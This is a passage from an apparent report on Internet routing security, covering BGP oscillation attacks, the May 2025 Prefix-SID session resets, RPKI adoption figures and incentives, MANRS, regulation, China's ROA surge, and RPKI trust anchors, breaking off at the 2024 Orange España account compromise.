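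Operators on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group, doubted the attack would do so much damage. In October 2025 Tom Beecher called it "highly implausible" and said the laboratory machines were far weaker than the carriers' routers. He also thought connecting to three specific carriers would cost too much. Matthew Petach replied that a single connection to a smaller network could be enough if that network passed the labels on. But he expected large routers to handle the attack, since they already process more than a million messages whenever a major connection restarts.

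Martin Tonusoo tried the attack himself and reported the results in the same discussion, *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack*. It caused the oscillation, which produced well over 10,000 messages per second. The delay to other routes depended on the software receiving the messages. With one program, other routes still arrived within a few hundred milliseconds, but with FRR, which the researchers had used, they took more than ten seconds. When he put a physical Juniper router into the ring and made it wait one second before sending updates, the rate fell from about 5,900 messages per second to 1,700, and the delay was less than two seconds.

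The oscillation is well established, but the forecast of widespread outages is much less certain. Limiting the rate of messages reduces the damage without removing the conflict. Stöger and colleagues would remove it by having carriers stop accepting requests to rank a customer's route below a peer's. Tonusoo suggested a narrower restriction. A vortex needs both requests, so a carrier could accept either one but refuse the combination. He found the combination to be rare in public data for three large carriers, so refusing it would affect few customers. Stöger and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a policy complies with the Gao–Rexford rules, which a carrier could use before offering its customers a new label.

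### The session resets of May 2025

Two vendors' software can also conflict when neither operator has an unusual policy. At 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, a BGP message about an ordinary block of 65,536 addresses began to spread with a damaged field whose data were all zeros. The field, Prefix-SID, helps direct traffic within a single network and does not normally belong in messages between networks. Ben Cartwright-Cox reconstructed the incident in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (2025), using the archive of bgp.tools, a service to which operators send copies of their routes.

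Most router software filtered the message if operators had set it up to tolerate errors. Juniper's software kept its own connections open but passed the damaged field on. Arista's software reset the BGP connection on which the message had arrived. Many carriers use Juniper routers, so a network with Arista equipment and a Juniper-based provider could lose its Internet access, probably for up to ten minutes. The message also spread through Internet exchanges, because many of their route servers run BIRD, a program that did not support the field and relayed it unfiltered.

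Cartwright-Cox counted about 100 affected networks, though he admits it is hard to be definitive. The bgp.tools collector normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 messages per second, but averaged well over 150,000 during the incident. Operators' reports on the day fit his account. One wrote to NANOG (2025) that his Juniper routers, with error tolerance switched on, had kept their connections, while a customer with Arista equipment had lost some.

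He could not establish who added the field. The damaged messages had several different origins, so a carrier in the middle of the path probably inserted it, and he narrowed the candidates to Starcloud and Hutchison. One of them may have configured an external connection as an internal one. So, unlike in the three-network example, somebody probably made a mistake. But the mistake caused an outage only because of a particular pairing of routers. An Arista router behind a provider that filtered the message would not have been affected, and neither would a Juniper router whose neighbours were all Juniper routers.

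Juniper's behaviour comes from a useful practice, passing on unfamiliar fields. In the IETF draft *BGP Attribute Escape*, Haas (2026) says this makes BGP easy to extend, because two networks can use a new feature before every network between them has upgraded. It also lets fields spread beyond the networks they were meant for. However, Juniper's software may well have been able to recognise this field as faulty, and Cartwright-Cox criticises the company for protecting its own routers while forwarding it, often to customers of the networks that own those routers. Deleting every unfamiliar field also causes problems, as the loss of the OTC mark at Arelion and GTT showed.

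The Gao–Rexford proof does not cover the events of May 2025, because in its model every message arrives intact. Preventing a repeat requires another restriction on routers. If a message has a damaged field but the router can still read which addresses the message concerns, the router must discard the route and keep the connection. A vendor can test this by sending damaged messages to one router, without trying every pairing of vendors. An operator whose routers pass the test also doesn't need to know what software its provider uses.

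## Measuring adoption and finding out why it was slow

Origin validation requires address holders to sign ROAs and network operators to reject routes that conflict with them. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) treats these as separate steps, and an adoption figure means little unless it is clear which step it measures. By autumn 2026, holders had signed ROAs for about two-thirds of all routes. The estimated share of networks rejecting conflicting routes was much lower, yet those routes hardly spread, because a few large carriers do most of the rejecting that limits their reach.

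### Counting signed routes

To measure signing, a researcher takes the routes from a router or a set of collectors, downloads the published ROAs, and checks the routes against them as a validating router would.

Adoption was slow at first. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) dates the RPKI standards to 2012 and reports that the signed share of the address space grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in the six years to April 2025, reaching 51.5% for IPv4. This implies that only about a fifth was signed in 2019, seven years after the standards. *Routing Security Landscape* (Madory, 2025) reports that a third of routes had ROAs in February 2022.

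Counts have since become frequent enough to form a series. Those below include figures from Hermoso's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) and APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), the weekly report from a router in Japan. The latest comes from *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, an analysis by IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses.

| Date | Signed share of IPv4 routes | Source |
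|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | just over 50% | Madory and Snijders, from a US government monitor |
| April 2025 | 55.8% | Gouda and colleagues |
| 31 January 2026 | 59.2% | APNIC |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | Hermoso |
| 20 June 2026 | 66.6% (705,032 of 1,058,575) | the weekly report on RIPE's mailing list |
| 26 July 2026 | 65.6% | Ipregistry, from Hurricane Electric's count |
| Autumn 2026 | 68% | IPinfo |

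The counts come from different routers and collectors, so a difference of a point or two between rows isn't evidence of a trend. For example, IPinfo's figure for a year earlier was 54%, lower than the count Gouda and colleagues had already made that April.

The weekly report shows much lower numbers in the autumn. The edition of 26 September on RIPE's list has only 467,595 valid routes, or 43.4%. The share was about the same on 10 October but rose to 55.0% a week later, a gain of 124,000 valid routes while the table stayed the same size. Other observers would have noticed if holders had signed or withdrawn ROAs on that scale, and IPinfo's data show no such drop. The program that produces the report was probably working from an incomplete set of signed records, so the June figure is the better one to quote from this series.

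### Routes, addresses and traffic

A network that announces 99 signed /24 blocks and one unsigned /8 has signed 99% of its routes but only 0.15% of its addresses, because a /8 holds almost 16.8 million addresses and a /24 holds only 256.

The real table contains a similar case. In June 2026, AS749, a US Department of Defense network, announced 3,138 routes, 0.3% of the total. By the weekly report's figures, those routes covered about 224 million addresses, or 7% of all announced addresses. None of the department's address space has valid ROAs. IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026) attributes 26% of the world's unprotected IPv4 addresses to the department, and calculates that without it the signed share for the United States would be 62% instead of 48%. The department began announcing most of this space in 2021 to watch for misuse and runs no services on it, so hijacking it would disturb few users.

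Counted by addresses, the worldwide share rose from 42.7% in September 2023 to 47.9% in September 2024, 53.1% in September 2025 and 65.0% in September 2026. Outside China, the share rose only 5.2 points in the last of those years, about the same as before, so the larger worldwide increase does not suggest that operators in general suddenly changed their minds.

Including IPv6 also changes the figure. In July 2026, Hurricane Electric counted ROAs for 65.6% of IPv4 routes, 73.5% of IPv6 routes and 67.2% of both together. The combined share had fallen slightly since late June because the table had grown by 29,000 routes, while the number of routes with ROAs had grown by only about 15,000.

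Madory and Snijders also weighted routes by traffic. In 2024, when barely half of IPv4 routes were valid, 70.3% of the traffic in Kentik's records went to valid routes, because the large content companies and consumer providers had signed early. Traffic is arguably what operators want to protect, though some small flows, such as domain name look-ups, matter out of proportion to their volume. Madory acknowledges that Kentik's customers are disproportionately American.

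These percentages don't measure safety, because a route with a ROA can still be hijacked. IPinfo found that 16.2% of the IPv4 routes with ROAs had the weakness that exposed Softaculous, a maximum length set too loosely, and that attackers could announce roughly 18 million smaller blocks by forging the origin. Hetzner tightened three ROAs after the attack, but 49 of its 63 covered routes still had the weakness a month later.

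### Finding out who rejects

Operators don't have to tell anyone whether they reject invalid routes, so researchers test for it by announcing routes that are invalid on purpose. RIPE NCC and Job Snijders each announce such routes alongside valid ones. If a network that sends its routes to a collector has the valid route but not the invalid one, that network, or one between it and the source of the test, is probably rejecting invalid routes.

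Users can also test their provider from a web page. Cloudflare's *The Internet is Getting Safer* (2020) describes a test in which the visitor's browser tries to reach two addresses, one on a valid route and one on an invalid route. If the browser reaches the second address, the provider fails. The test shows whether an invalid route can reach the user, but not which network blocked it, so a provider that checks nothing can pass if the carrier above it rejects invalid routes.

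Some providers cheated by blocking only Cloudflare's test address, using a firewall or a rule written by hand, while still accepting every other invalid route. Cloudflare left them out of its list of networks that had adopted the check. One of these providers blocked the address by creating a blackhole route for a smaller block containing it, and the route leaked to other networks, causing a hijack.

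Hermoso reports that in February 2026 invalid routes were being rejected at 26.6% of the measurement points used by APNIC Labs, the registry's research group. The share was 61.3% in ARIN's region (North America), 35.3% in RIPE NCC's and 13.2% in APNIC's. Indonesia's rejection rate was only a little over 22%, even though address holders there had signed for 90.6% of the country's IPv4 space.

Ipregistry, drawing on Prado's analysis for RIPE Labs, reports that only 12.3% of networks had full protection from origin validation and 36.2% did not validate at all. That leaves about half with partial protection. These figures count every network equally, whatever its size, so the 12.3% can't be read as a share of users.

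### How a few carriers protect the rest

Measurements of how far invalid routes travel suggest that a false route no longer reaches most of the Internet, although those estimates alone would imply that it does.

Madory and Snijders counted how many of the networks feeding Routeviews, a public archive at the University of Oregon, held each invalid IPv4 route. The average fell from 82.5 in January 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024, a drop of 24%. They call the measure noisy because the set of invalid routes keeps changing, but counts for the deliberate test routes fell similarly. Rejection was already having an effect when the series began. In 2022 they estimated that an invalid label cut a route's reach by half to two-thirds.

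IPinfo's figures for 2026 show a much larger difference. A typical valid route was visible from 596 observation points, a typical route without a ROA from 595, and a typical invalid route from two. The first two figures show that holders lose no reach by failing to sign. The third probably overstates the effect of rejection, because nearly half of all invalid routes appeared at a single observation point, and many of those may be internal routes that a network shares with a collector but never announces to anyone else. Madory and Snijders dropped every route seen from fewer than ten points for this reason, but doing so also removes any false route that other networks stopped almost at once.

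A fairer comparison uses routes from the same operator. The Italian provider WIND TRE announces 34 routes that its own ROAs forbid, 19 because the blocks are too small and 15 because the ROA names the company's other network. None of these routes reaches more than 77 of IPinfo's observation points, while the signed blocks around them reach about 617. WIND TRE may announce some of the smaller blocks to fewer neighbours, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

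The export convention explains this. A false route that starts at a small network has to pass through a carrier to spread widely. If the carrier rejects it, its peers and other customers never receive it from that carrier, even if they check nothing themselves. But about 86% of networks in the June table passed on no one else's routes, so when one of them rejects a false route, it protects only its own users.

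Several of the largest carriers began rejecting RPKI-invalid routes in 2020, including GTT in May and Cogent and Hurricane Electric in June. By April 2024, all but one of the carriers that buy no transit had started, according to Madory and Snijders. Sparkle followed in February 2026 (Donnini 2026, *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*).

A carrier protects other networks most by rejecting invalid routes from its customers. PCCW accepted Pakistan Telecom's false route over a customer connection in 2008. The American carrier Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2022, which changed very little because nearly all of its large peers were already rejecting them. On 1 April 2024 it began rejecting them from its customers too. Part of Zayo's network stopped carrying one long-standing invalid route at 16:24 UTC that day, and other parts followed over the next two weeks.

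Protection by carriers has gaps because false routes can still spread between peers at Internet exchanges, or among the customers of a provider that doesn't check routes. Donnini also describes "stealthy hijacks", reported in research that APNIC published, in which the victim's neighbours reject the false route but their traffic still reaches the hijacker because it crosses an older network that accepted it. The neighbours can't detect the hijack from their own routing tables, which look normal.

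### Who pays and who benefits

A hypothetical example helps explain why rejection lagged behind signing. Suppose a hijack would cost an address holder 100 if every network followed the false route, and proportionately less if some rejected it. Signing ROAs and keeping them current costs 5, so signing is worthwhile once more than 5% of networks reject the false route.

Now suppose an operator carries traffic for other networks, and rejecting invalid routes costs it 10. Most of that cost comes from lost traffic and angry calls when someone signs the wrong thing and makes a harmless route invalid. If every holder has signed, rejection saves the operator 4 and everyone else 40. If only a tenth have signed, it saves the operator 0.4 and everyone else 4.

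| Networks rejecting | Holders who have signed | Holder's net gain from signing | Operator's net gain from rejecting | Net gain to everyone from that operator's rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | −3 | −9.6 | −5.6 |
| 30% | 60% | +25 | −7.6 | +16.4 |
| 30% | 100% | +25 | −6 | +34 |

In the first row nobody has a reason to start. In the other two, holders gain by signing, but a self-interested operator still doesn't reject, even when every holder has signed and rejecting would make the Internet as a whole much better off. The amounts are arbitrary, but the pattern resembles what Hermoso describes. Operators sign first because the risk is low and the benefit is clear. They put off rejecting because they fear dropping legitimate traffic, haven't finished checking their customers' routes, or depend on old systems for setting up customers.

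Yet the large carriers did start rejecting invalid routes, and the example leaves out some likely reasons. A carrier loses less by rejecting when other carriers do the same. The first to drop a harmless invalid route gets the blame, because its customers can see that the site still works through a competitor. Once most carriers reject, the site is unreachable from nearly everywhere and its owner has to correct the ROA. Operators can also estimate the loss in advance. Kentik labelled traffic records so that its customers could see how much traffic they would lose by rejecting invalid routes. In cases like WIND TRE's, the loss may be close to nothing because the traffic can follow the larger signed block instead.

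A small network has even less reason to check routes itself if its carrier already rejects false ones. The carrier has removed most of them, so the small network would do all the work of running its own checks for little extra safety. This may be one reason why the share of networks with full protection is still so low. A rule-maker who wants to stop false routes from spreading can probably tolerate that low share, as long as the carriers keep rejecting those routes.

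In *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), Gill, Schapira and Goldberg proposed a way around the incentive problem for path signing, whose security benefits appear only after many networks have adopted it. They doubted that concern for security would get operators that far, so they relied on revenue. Governments or industry groups would persuade a few networks to begin, and providers would set up a simple version for their small customers. Adopters would then use security to break ties between otherwise equally good routes. A carrier with a signed path would win paying traffic from a rival without one, so the rival would adopt too. In their simulations, most of the Internet eventually adopted path signing.

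Origin validation has spread without that reward. A carrier that rejects a route carries less traffic, and its signed routes travel no further than unsigned ones. But the early adopters, large carriers and content companies, resemble those in the model.

Two years later, *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) examined what path signing would achieve while only some networks used it. The study surveyed 100 operators about how they would rank signed routes. Under the most popular policies, path signing added only a meagre benefit over origin validation. Operators would generally rank security below cost or path length, so a router could abandon a genuine signed route for a false unsigned one that was cheaper or shorter. Origin validation avoids this problem when operators reject invalid routes outright, because routers then never compare those routes on cost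 or length. The result also suggests that it was reasonable for operators to adopt origin validation, which was easier to deploy, and leave path signing almost unused.

### What held signers back

Signing is more of a burden for some address holders than it is in the payoff example. To find the stage at which holders get stuck, Gouda and colleagues borrowed a model from research on how new products spread. In this model, an organisation hears of a product, plans for it, deploys it and then keeps using it. By early 2025, 49.3% of the organisations that hold addresses directly from a registry had signed at least one ROA.

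Some holders have probably never considered signing. Among networks that two public directories classify the same way, Internet providers had signed for 79% of their routes and hosting companies for 74%, compared with 27% for universities and schools and 21% for governments. Gouda and colleagues suggest that people who run university networks rarely attend the meetings where operators discuss RPKI. They infer this from which kinds of network lag, because they could not measure awareness directly.

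Planning ROAs is harder than it looks because a carrier may have let customers announce parts of its address space from their own networks. If the carrier signs a ROA for its /16 and names only itself, a customer's route for a /24 inside that block becomes invalid at once, and networks that reject invalid routes will cut the customer off. The carrier has to find every such route first and sign for the smallest blocks before the large one. Under some contracts, it must also wait for the customer to request the ROA, and the customer may not know what a ROA is.

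Large carriers told the researchers that this coordination slowed them down considerably. Some were still below 20% in April 2025, despite having plenty of skilled engineers. A carelessly written ROA is also more dangerous now that more networks reject invalid routes, whereas it did little harm when nobody checked it.

Registries also create obstacles. In ARIN's region, organisations with addresses from before the registry existed must sign a legal agreement before they can issue ROAs. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, requires an extra certificate and has had years of legal and financial trouble. Legal terms also affect whether networks reject invalid routes. Snijders announces two invalid test routes, one with its ROA under ARIN and the other under RIPE NCC. The ARIN route spreads slightly further. He and Madory attribute this to some providers refusing the lengthy agreement required to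 use ARIN's records.

Even so, Gouda and colleagues estimate that holders could have signed for 47% of the remaining IPv4 routes, about a fifth of the whole table at the time, with minimal technical effort. Ten organisations could have raised IPv4 coverage by 7% and IPv6 coverage by 19%.

Finally, some holders create ROAs and later lose them. The African carrier SEACOM lost four of its six ROAs on 1 January 2026. One had covered a block of about a million addresses, which still had no ROA in late September. Saudi Telecom went more than five months without ROAs for six large blocks before restoring them. A missing ROA causes no outage, so the operator gets no warning that its protection has gone. Gouda and colleagues found similar losses of ROAs at five networks and suspect that some had failed to renew them.

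### Did signing reduce hijacks?

Curator counted 38.2% fewer networks hijacking routes in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but only 6.4% fewer leaking them, and it credited ROAs for the difference. Curator sells security services, so it has some interest in how people see these threats, but leaks are a sensible comparison because ROAs hardly affect them. If the number of hijacking networks would otherwise have fallen at the same rate as the number of leaking networks, ROAs account for a fall of about 34% (1 − 0.618/0.936).

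The timing also fits, since the signed share of IPv4 addresses rose 12 points over the same year. But the figures CNews reports are percentages for a single quarter, without the counts, and they cover networks rather than incidents or victims. In the same quarter, Curator recorded 11 leaks and one hijack with global reach, a total it considered abnormally high.

A falling count can also have several causes. When carriers drop a false route close to its source, fewer observers see it, so the network responsible may disappear from the statistics even if it makes just as many mistakes. RPKI would still have succeeded, but by containing mistakes rather than preventing them. Attackers may also have switched to forged paths with a correct origin, as the campaign against Chinese networks did in July, and a count of false origins would not include these.

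Better evidence comes from cases where the same mistake involved both signed and unsigned blocks. Madory reports that when Brazilian providers leaked their false routes for X in 2024, only the routes for blocks without ROAs appeared in public data. The providers, motive and week were the same for both kinds of block, so the ROAs are the obvious explanation for the difference. Curator could apply the same test to its own records by counting hijacks of signed and unsigned blocks separately.

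## Choosing between voluntary norms, customer pressure and law

An operator that carries other networks' traffic gains little by rejecting false routes, even when everyone else would gain a lot. No authority can order every operator to reject them, so supporters of routing security have tried other approaches. Operators promise one another to meet a minimum standard, customers and carriers set conditions for doing business, and governments regulate operators within their borders.

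### What operators promise one another

A group of operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. The Internet Society ran it until 2024, when the non-profit Global Cyber Alliance took over the secretariat. According to the Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026), MANRS had grown from 13 operators to more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, though monthly growth had flattened.

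MANRS has separate programmes for network operators, cloud and content companies, Internet exchanges and equipment makers. A network operator must do three things:

- Check the routes that its customers announce, and stop incorrect ones from spreading.
- Keep its contact details up to date in a public database.
- Register the routes it intends to announce, either in RPKI or in an Internet Routing Registry, an older kind of database with looser checks.

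MANRS also recommends that operators block packets with forged sender addresses. This is optional for operators but mandatory for cloud and content companies.

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) compared members' promises with public routing data from May 2022. An operator met the registration requirement if records supported at least 90% of the routes it announced, and 810 of 849 member networks did. Of those 810, 95 announced no routes, but the pass rate without them is still 95%. Of the 39 networks that failed, 24 belonged to one large provider. Over 83% of members met the filtering requirement.

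Members had also signed more of their routes than other networks with a similar number of customers:

| Customer networks | Members whose routes were all RPKI-valid | Non-members whose routes were all RPKI-valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 264 of 433 (61%) | 16,492 of 66,735 (25%) |
| 3 to 180 | 129 of 311 (41%) | 1,044 of 4,395 (24%) |
| More than 180 | 3 of 24 (13%) | 5 of 85 (6%) |

This doesn't prove that joining changed anyone's behaviour, because careful operators are more likely to join. But if that were the whole explanation, members should also do better on the optional action, blocking forged sender addresses, and there is little evidence that they do. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no sign that members were more likely to block them. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that in 2023 passed on packets with addresses that should never appear on the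 public Internet. MANRS members ran 359 of them, and 124 of those were known not to have taken the optional action. The requirement itself may therefore have some effect, but self-interest could also explain the difference, since signing routes protects the signer while blocking forged addresses mostly protects other people.

The usual complaint about MANRS is that nobody enforces it. When Du and colleagues wrote, the Internet Society sent each member a private monthly report and declined to publish which members had failed. Members also choose which of their networks to enrol, and 117 organisations announced some of their addresses from networks they had left out. These omissions may be mostly oversights rather than evasion. The researchers looked closely at six organisations, and in five of them at least some of the unlisted networks met the standard anyway. One operator said it might have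 missed some of its newer network numbers.

Andrei Robachevsky of the Global Cyber Alliance defends MANRS's low requirements as a minimum baseline and argues that routing incidents would fall significantly if most networks met them. Respondents to a 2026 survey, mostly experienced participants, saw no need for a major overhaul and asked for clearer rules and stronger auditing rather than a higher standard.

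Majority membership is a long way off, and the number of members is a poor measure of their influence. A recruiting drive in Brazil brought in many small networks but added only 0.24% of the announced IPv4 address space. China Telecom, which joined in 2020, added 4.0% alone. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since then, after a decade in which China Telecom was involved in several. Membership may have helped, but some of the world's largest carriers also began rejecting invalid routes in 2020, which would have contained some Chinese mistakes.

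### What customers and carriers can insist on

Customers can make a voluntary promise a condition of sale. The Global Cyber Alliance wants large companies to do this, and is planning a MANRS programme for businesses that buy connectivity. Few of them ask about routing, and it seldom appears in their risk assessments or service contracts. Research on large American companies in finance, health and the car industry found that most lagged in signing their own routes. Donnini sees more interest, and says security teams are asking how much of their traffic would fail if their providers dropped invalid routes. Her employer, IPinfo, sells data that would help answer that question.

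The wording of a purchasing condition matters because a provider may reject invalid routes from some networks but not others. In 2022 Zayo could truthfully have told a buyer that it rejected invalid routes, although it still accepted them from its customers. The Internet Society's *MANRS+* describes a stricter tier for transit providers that would make it easier for buyers to ask about this, with separate requirements for origin validation and for filtering customers' routes. For each requirement, the working group specified whether a provider may simply declare compliance or must submit to an audit or a measurement.

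Even a well-written contract may not bind the carrier that spreads a false route. Softaculous was a customer of Hetzner and could have asked it to tighten its ROA. But the false route spread through Zet.net, and nothing suggests that Softaculous bought anything from Zet.net. People hurt by a careless carrier are often not its customers, so they can't pressure it by threatening to leave.

Public lists put pressure on operators without requiring a contract. Cloudflare's website "Is BGP Safe Yet?" names networks that do and don't reject invalid routes, whereas the Internet Society kept its members' failures private. Cloudflare's site has readers far from the company's own market. CNNIC's *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), from China's national Internet registry, links to it and advises businesses to ask their providers whether they check routes. However, operators may work on their score instead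 of their security, as some did by blocking only Cloudflare's test address. A list also gives little leverage to a household with only one available provider.

The most effective pressure of this kind has come from carriers that refuse their customers' invalid routes. A carrier can do this without a new law or an agreement with its competitors, and the refusal gives the customer an immediate reason to correct its records.

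Refusal can also cut off networks that make honest mistakes. Kentik reports that a misconfiguration took North Korea's Internet offline while the country was creating a ROA for its four IPv4 routes. A carrier can reduce this risk by introducing enforcement gradually. CNNIC recommends that an operator first monitor validation results without enforcing them, then enforce them partially, and then fully.

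### What governments have tried

The United States came close to regulating routing security and then stopped. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry in February 2022. Du and colleagues link the inquiry to outsiders' inability to tell how well MANRS, a voluntary scheme, was working.

In June 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed that every broadband provider write a confidential plan describing what it had done and would do about BGP's weaknesses. The largest providers would also publish quarterly figures on their progress. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the FCC generally preferred reporting to detailed instructions, but providers would still face new burdens.

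In comments reported by Communications Daily (2024), Verizon asked the FCC to avoid "rules that drive service providers to prioritize specific BGP technologies in specific ways". It argued that burdensome reporting targets could have this effect just as direct orders would, and it favoured a collaborative, risk-based approach. It also questioned the FCC's legal authority and complained that duties such as rejecting invalid routes would fall on the few broadband providers that also sell transit.

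The complaint about specific technologies is partly justified. A quarterly count of signed routes would have included Hetzner's hijacked block as protected, even though its ROA set a loose maximum length. Regulators have also backed the wrong technology. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how the European Community and national telephone administrations endorsed OSI, a rival to the Internet's protocols, in the 1980s. OSI's specifications were so complex that companies struggled to build compatible products, and the American and European mandates faded as the Internet grew.

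Verizon's complaint about singling out transit providers is weaker as a policy argument, whatever its legal merits. Filtering by transit providers protects other networks, including those abroad, so a rule for these providers would partly overcome the limits of national law.

The proposal has been dormant since September 2024. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, records no later step and lists the proposal among long-term actions, with the next action "undetermined". The FCC has not withdrawn it, but a revival looks unlikely. In November 2025 the FCC withdrew a separate, broader set of cybersecurity measures, saying that they were based on a misreading of the law and would have been ineffective. An FCC fact sheet also cited providers' agreement to take extensive steps of their own.

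In its roadmap of 3 September 2024, the White House proposed using the government's power as a buyer to improve routing security. According to FedTech's *Fixing BGP's Security Vulnerabilities Is Essential to Restoring Trust* (2024), the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted the government's budget office to guide agencies in signing their own routes. It also suggested requiring similar measures from federal network service contractors and recipients of federal infrastructure grants. These recommendations bind a company only if an agency writes them into its contract or grant.

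The Netherlands also relies on public purchasing. Under its "comply or explain" policy, public bodies that buy IT are expected to require the open standards on a government list, which includes RPKI, or give a reason for not doing so. A government can run such a policy without regulating operators. But a buyer can keep explaining instead of complying, and an operator with no public customers can ignore the policy.

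The European Union's NIS2 directive, in force since 2023, obliges organisations in important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. A hospital or power company might therefore have to ask its provider about routing. At the MANRS meeting in June 2026, Nick Hilliard of INEX, an Internet exchange, said that NIS2 and two related EU laws were drawing in more and more suppliers. He saw this as a reason for operators to write good standards themselves, because otherwise somebody else would.

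Laws can also cause false routes. Pakistan Telecom and Rcom were both carrying out government orders to block a service when they announced other companies' addresses. Each government evidently failed to make sure that operators could block the service without announcing a route abroad. Any state that orders such blocks could at least forbid operators from announcing these routes abroad.

### China's signing as a test case

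China seems the natural place to see what an order can achieve. The signed share of its routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to APNIC, an increase whose scale Kentik calls unprecedented. The number of Chinese networks named in at least one authorisation rose from 290 to 806. But a single authorisation, for China Mobile's backbone network, grew from 69 entries to 19,975 and accounts for about a fifth of the whole increase.

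No published order explains the surge. The closest is a guideline on Internet resources from four government departments. They released it on 13 July, more than three months after the signing began, according to *MIIT, CAC, NDRC, and NDA Jointly Release Guiding Opinions*, a note from the American technology trade group USITO. USITO calls the guideline primarily a strategic roadmap. Tang (2026), in *Driving High-quality Development of Internet Fundamental Resources*, lists RPKI among the technologies that national research programmes should improve and mentions no duty to sign.

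The evidence of preparation is much better. CNNIC wrote its October 2025 guide together with China Mobile and the research institutes of China Telecom and China Unicom, so the main carriers had agreed on a method six months before the surge. Yu (2026), in *CNNIC Update*, lists a forum on routing security, a joint technical test across networks, and three training sessions in 2025 that drew more than 400 people in total. The hijacks of Chinese addresses that BGPKIT traced can't have prompted the signing, because they began in June.

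The guide is advice, though parts of it are firmly worded. Address holders "must" sign for the blocks they announce, while network operators "may choose" to reject invalid routes. CNNIC and the carriers appeal to network sovereignty and national security, and warn that networks without RPKI may become harder to reach or even marginalised. To argue for action in China, they also cite the White House roadmap (which they date to 2023 instead of 2024) as a sign that the United States treats routing as a strategic matter, although the roadmap bound hardly anyone there.

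The three big carriers are state-owned, and officials could have told them privately to sign, so we can't tell from this case whether law works better than persuasion. Whoever made the decision, signing can go very quickly when a few organisations hold most of the addresses and a national registry helps them. A country whose addresses belong to thousands of unrelated companies couldn't match that speed simply by issuing an order.

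Indonesia's signed share made a similar but smaller jump, from 66% to 90%, which APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025) credits to coordinated technical action. Yet rejection there has lagged far behind signing. The same could easily happen in China, since the 81% measures signing and the guide leaves rejection optional. APNIC (2026) is trying to help with rejection. In May it agreed with an Internet exchange in Hangzhou, which has more than 300 member networks, to train operators and keep a local copy of the signed records so that Chinese networks can check routes faster. Provincial officials attended the ceremony for the agreement.

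### Why HTTPS spread and DNSSEC did not

Two other repairs to the Internet show how these kinds of pressure can combine. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, became a standard in 2000. For years it was largely confined to payments, where the card industry's rules required it. This purchasing condition worked well, but only for businesses that needed to take cards. Other website owners who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate and install it, which was difficult, and visitors hardly noticed if a site didn't have it.

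Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes for the eventual spread of HTTPS. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated much of the work. Browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came close together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the mandate wasn't enough by itself. It covered only federal sites, and in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default.

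DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that turns names such as example.com into addresses. It dates from 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption in single digits, partly because each adopter gains little until others join. In 2008 the US government required its agencies to sign their .gov names. But the major browsers never warned visitors about unsigned names, so website owners lost no visitors by ignoring DNSSEC.

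RPKI falls somewhere between the two. The registries' online tools do for ROAs roughly what Let's Encrypt did for certificates, and the Dutch policy resembles the federal mandate. RPKI has no real counterpart to the browser warning, because an address holder that has signed no ROAs faces no penalty.

Carriers can't yet reject every unsigned route, but a carrier could require each new customer to sign its routes before the connection goes live. Signing would spread one contract at a time, and a customer that hadn't signed would discover the omission before anyone depended on the connection.

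## Deciding who vouches for whom and planning for their failure

A carrier that asks its customers to sign ROAs is also asking them to depend on a regional Internet registry. Five registries issue the certificates that all RPKI signatures depend on, and they can revoke those certificates. BGP alone gives no one that power. A registry's mistake, a break-in at one of its accounts or a court order against it can therefore change routes on other continents without any operator there making a decision.

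### Five roots that each cover every address

The certificates form a tree. A registry certifies a provider's addresses, and the provider can certify a customer's share of them. Each authority can sign only for addresses in its own certificate. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with website certificates, where almost any authority can vouch for any site.

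The restriction does not work at the top of the tree. Each registry signs its own root certificate, known as a trust anchor, and operators install all five registries' keys in their caches. According to APNIC Labs' *Models of Trust for the RPKI*, each of the five root certificates lists every address on the Internet. A cache would accept a ROA for a German company's addresses under the African registry's root, because it cannot determine which registry is responsible for those addresses.

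The reason is administrative, since addresses have moved between registries for decades. AFRINIC, the African registry, now administers the block 154.0.0.0/8, but ARIN still keeps many of the older entries inside it. Under an early plan, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which hands large blocks to the registries, would have run a single root, but its records do not show these later moves. If a company in that block had transferred its addresses from ARIN to RIPE NCC under this plan, AFRINIC might have had to reissue certificates for a transaction it had no part in. With five all-inclusive roots, the old registry revokes one certificate and the new registry issues another. The drawback is that anyone who can coerce one registry into signing a false certificate can mislead caches everywhere.

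Many address holders also leave the signing to their registry. In *RPKI availability concerns*, a paper for APNIC, Harrison (2025) reports that most APNIC account holders use a hosted service, in which APNIC runs the certificate authority and the holder makes changes through a web portal. Anyone who can log in to such an account can sign ROAs without having the private key.

### The password at Orange España

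An intruder did this to Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, on 3 January 2024. The password for its RIPE NCC account, "ripeadmin", had appeared in a public collection of stolen credentials. The account did not have two-factor authentication, according to Cartwright-Cox's slides *Signed but not secure* (2024).
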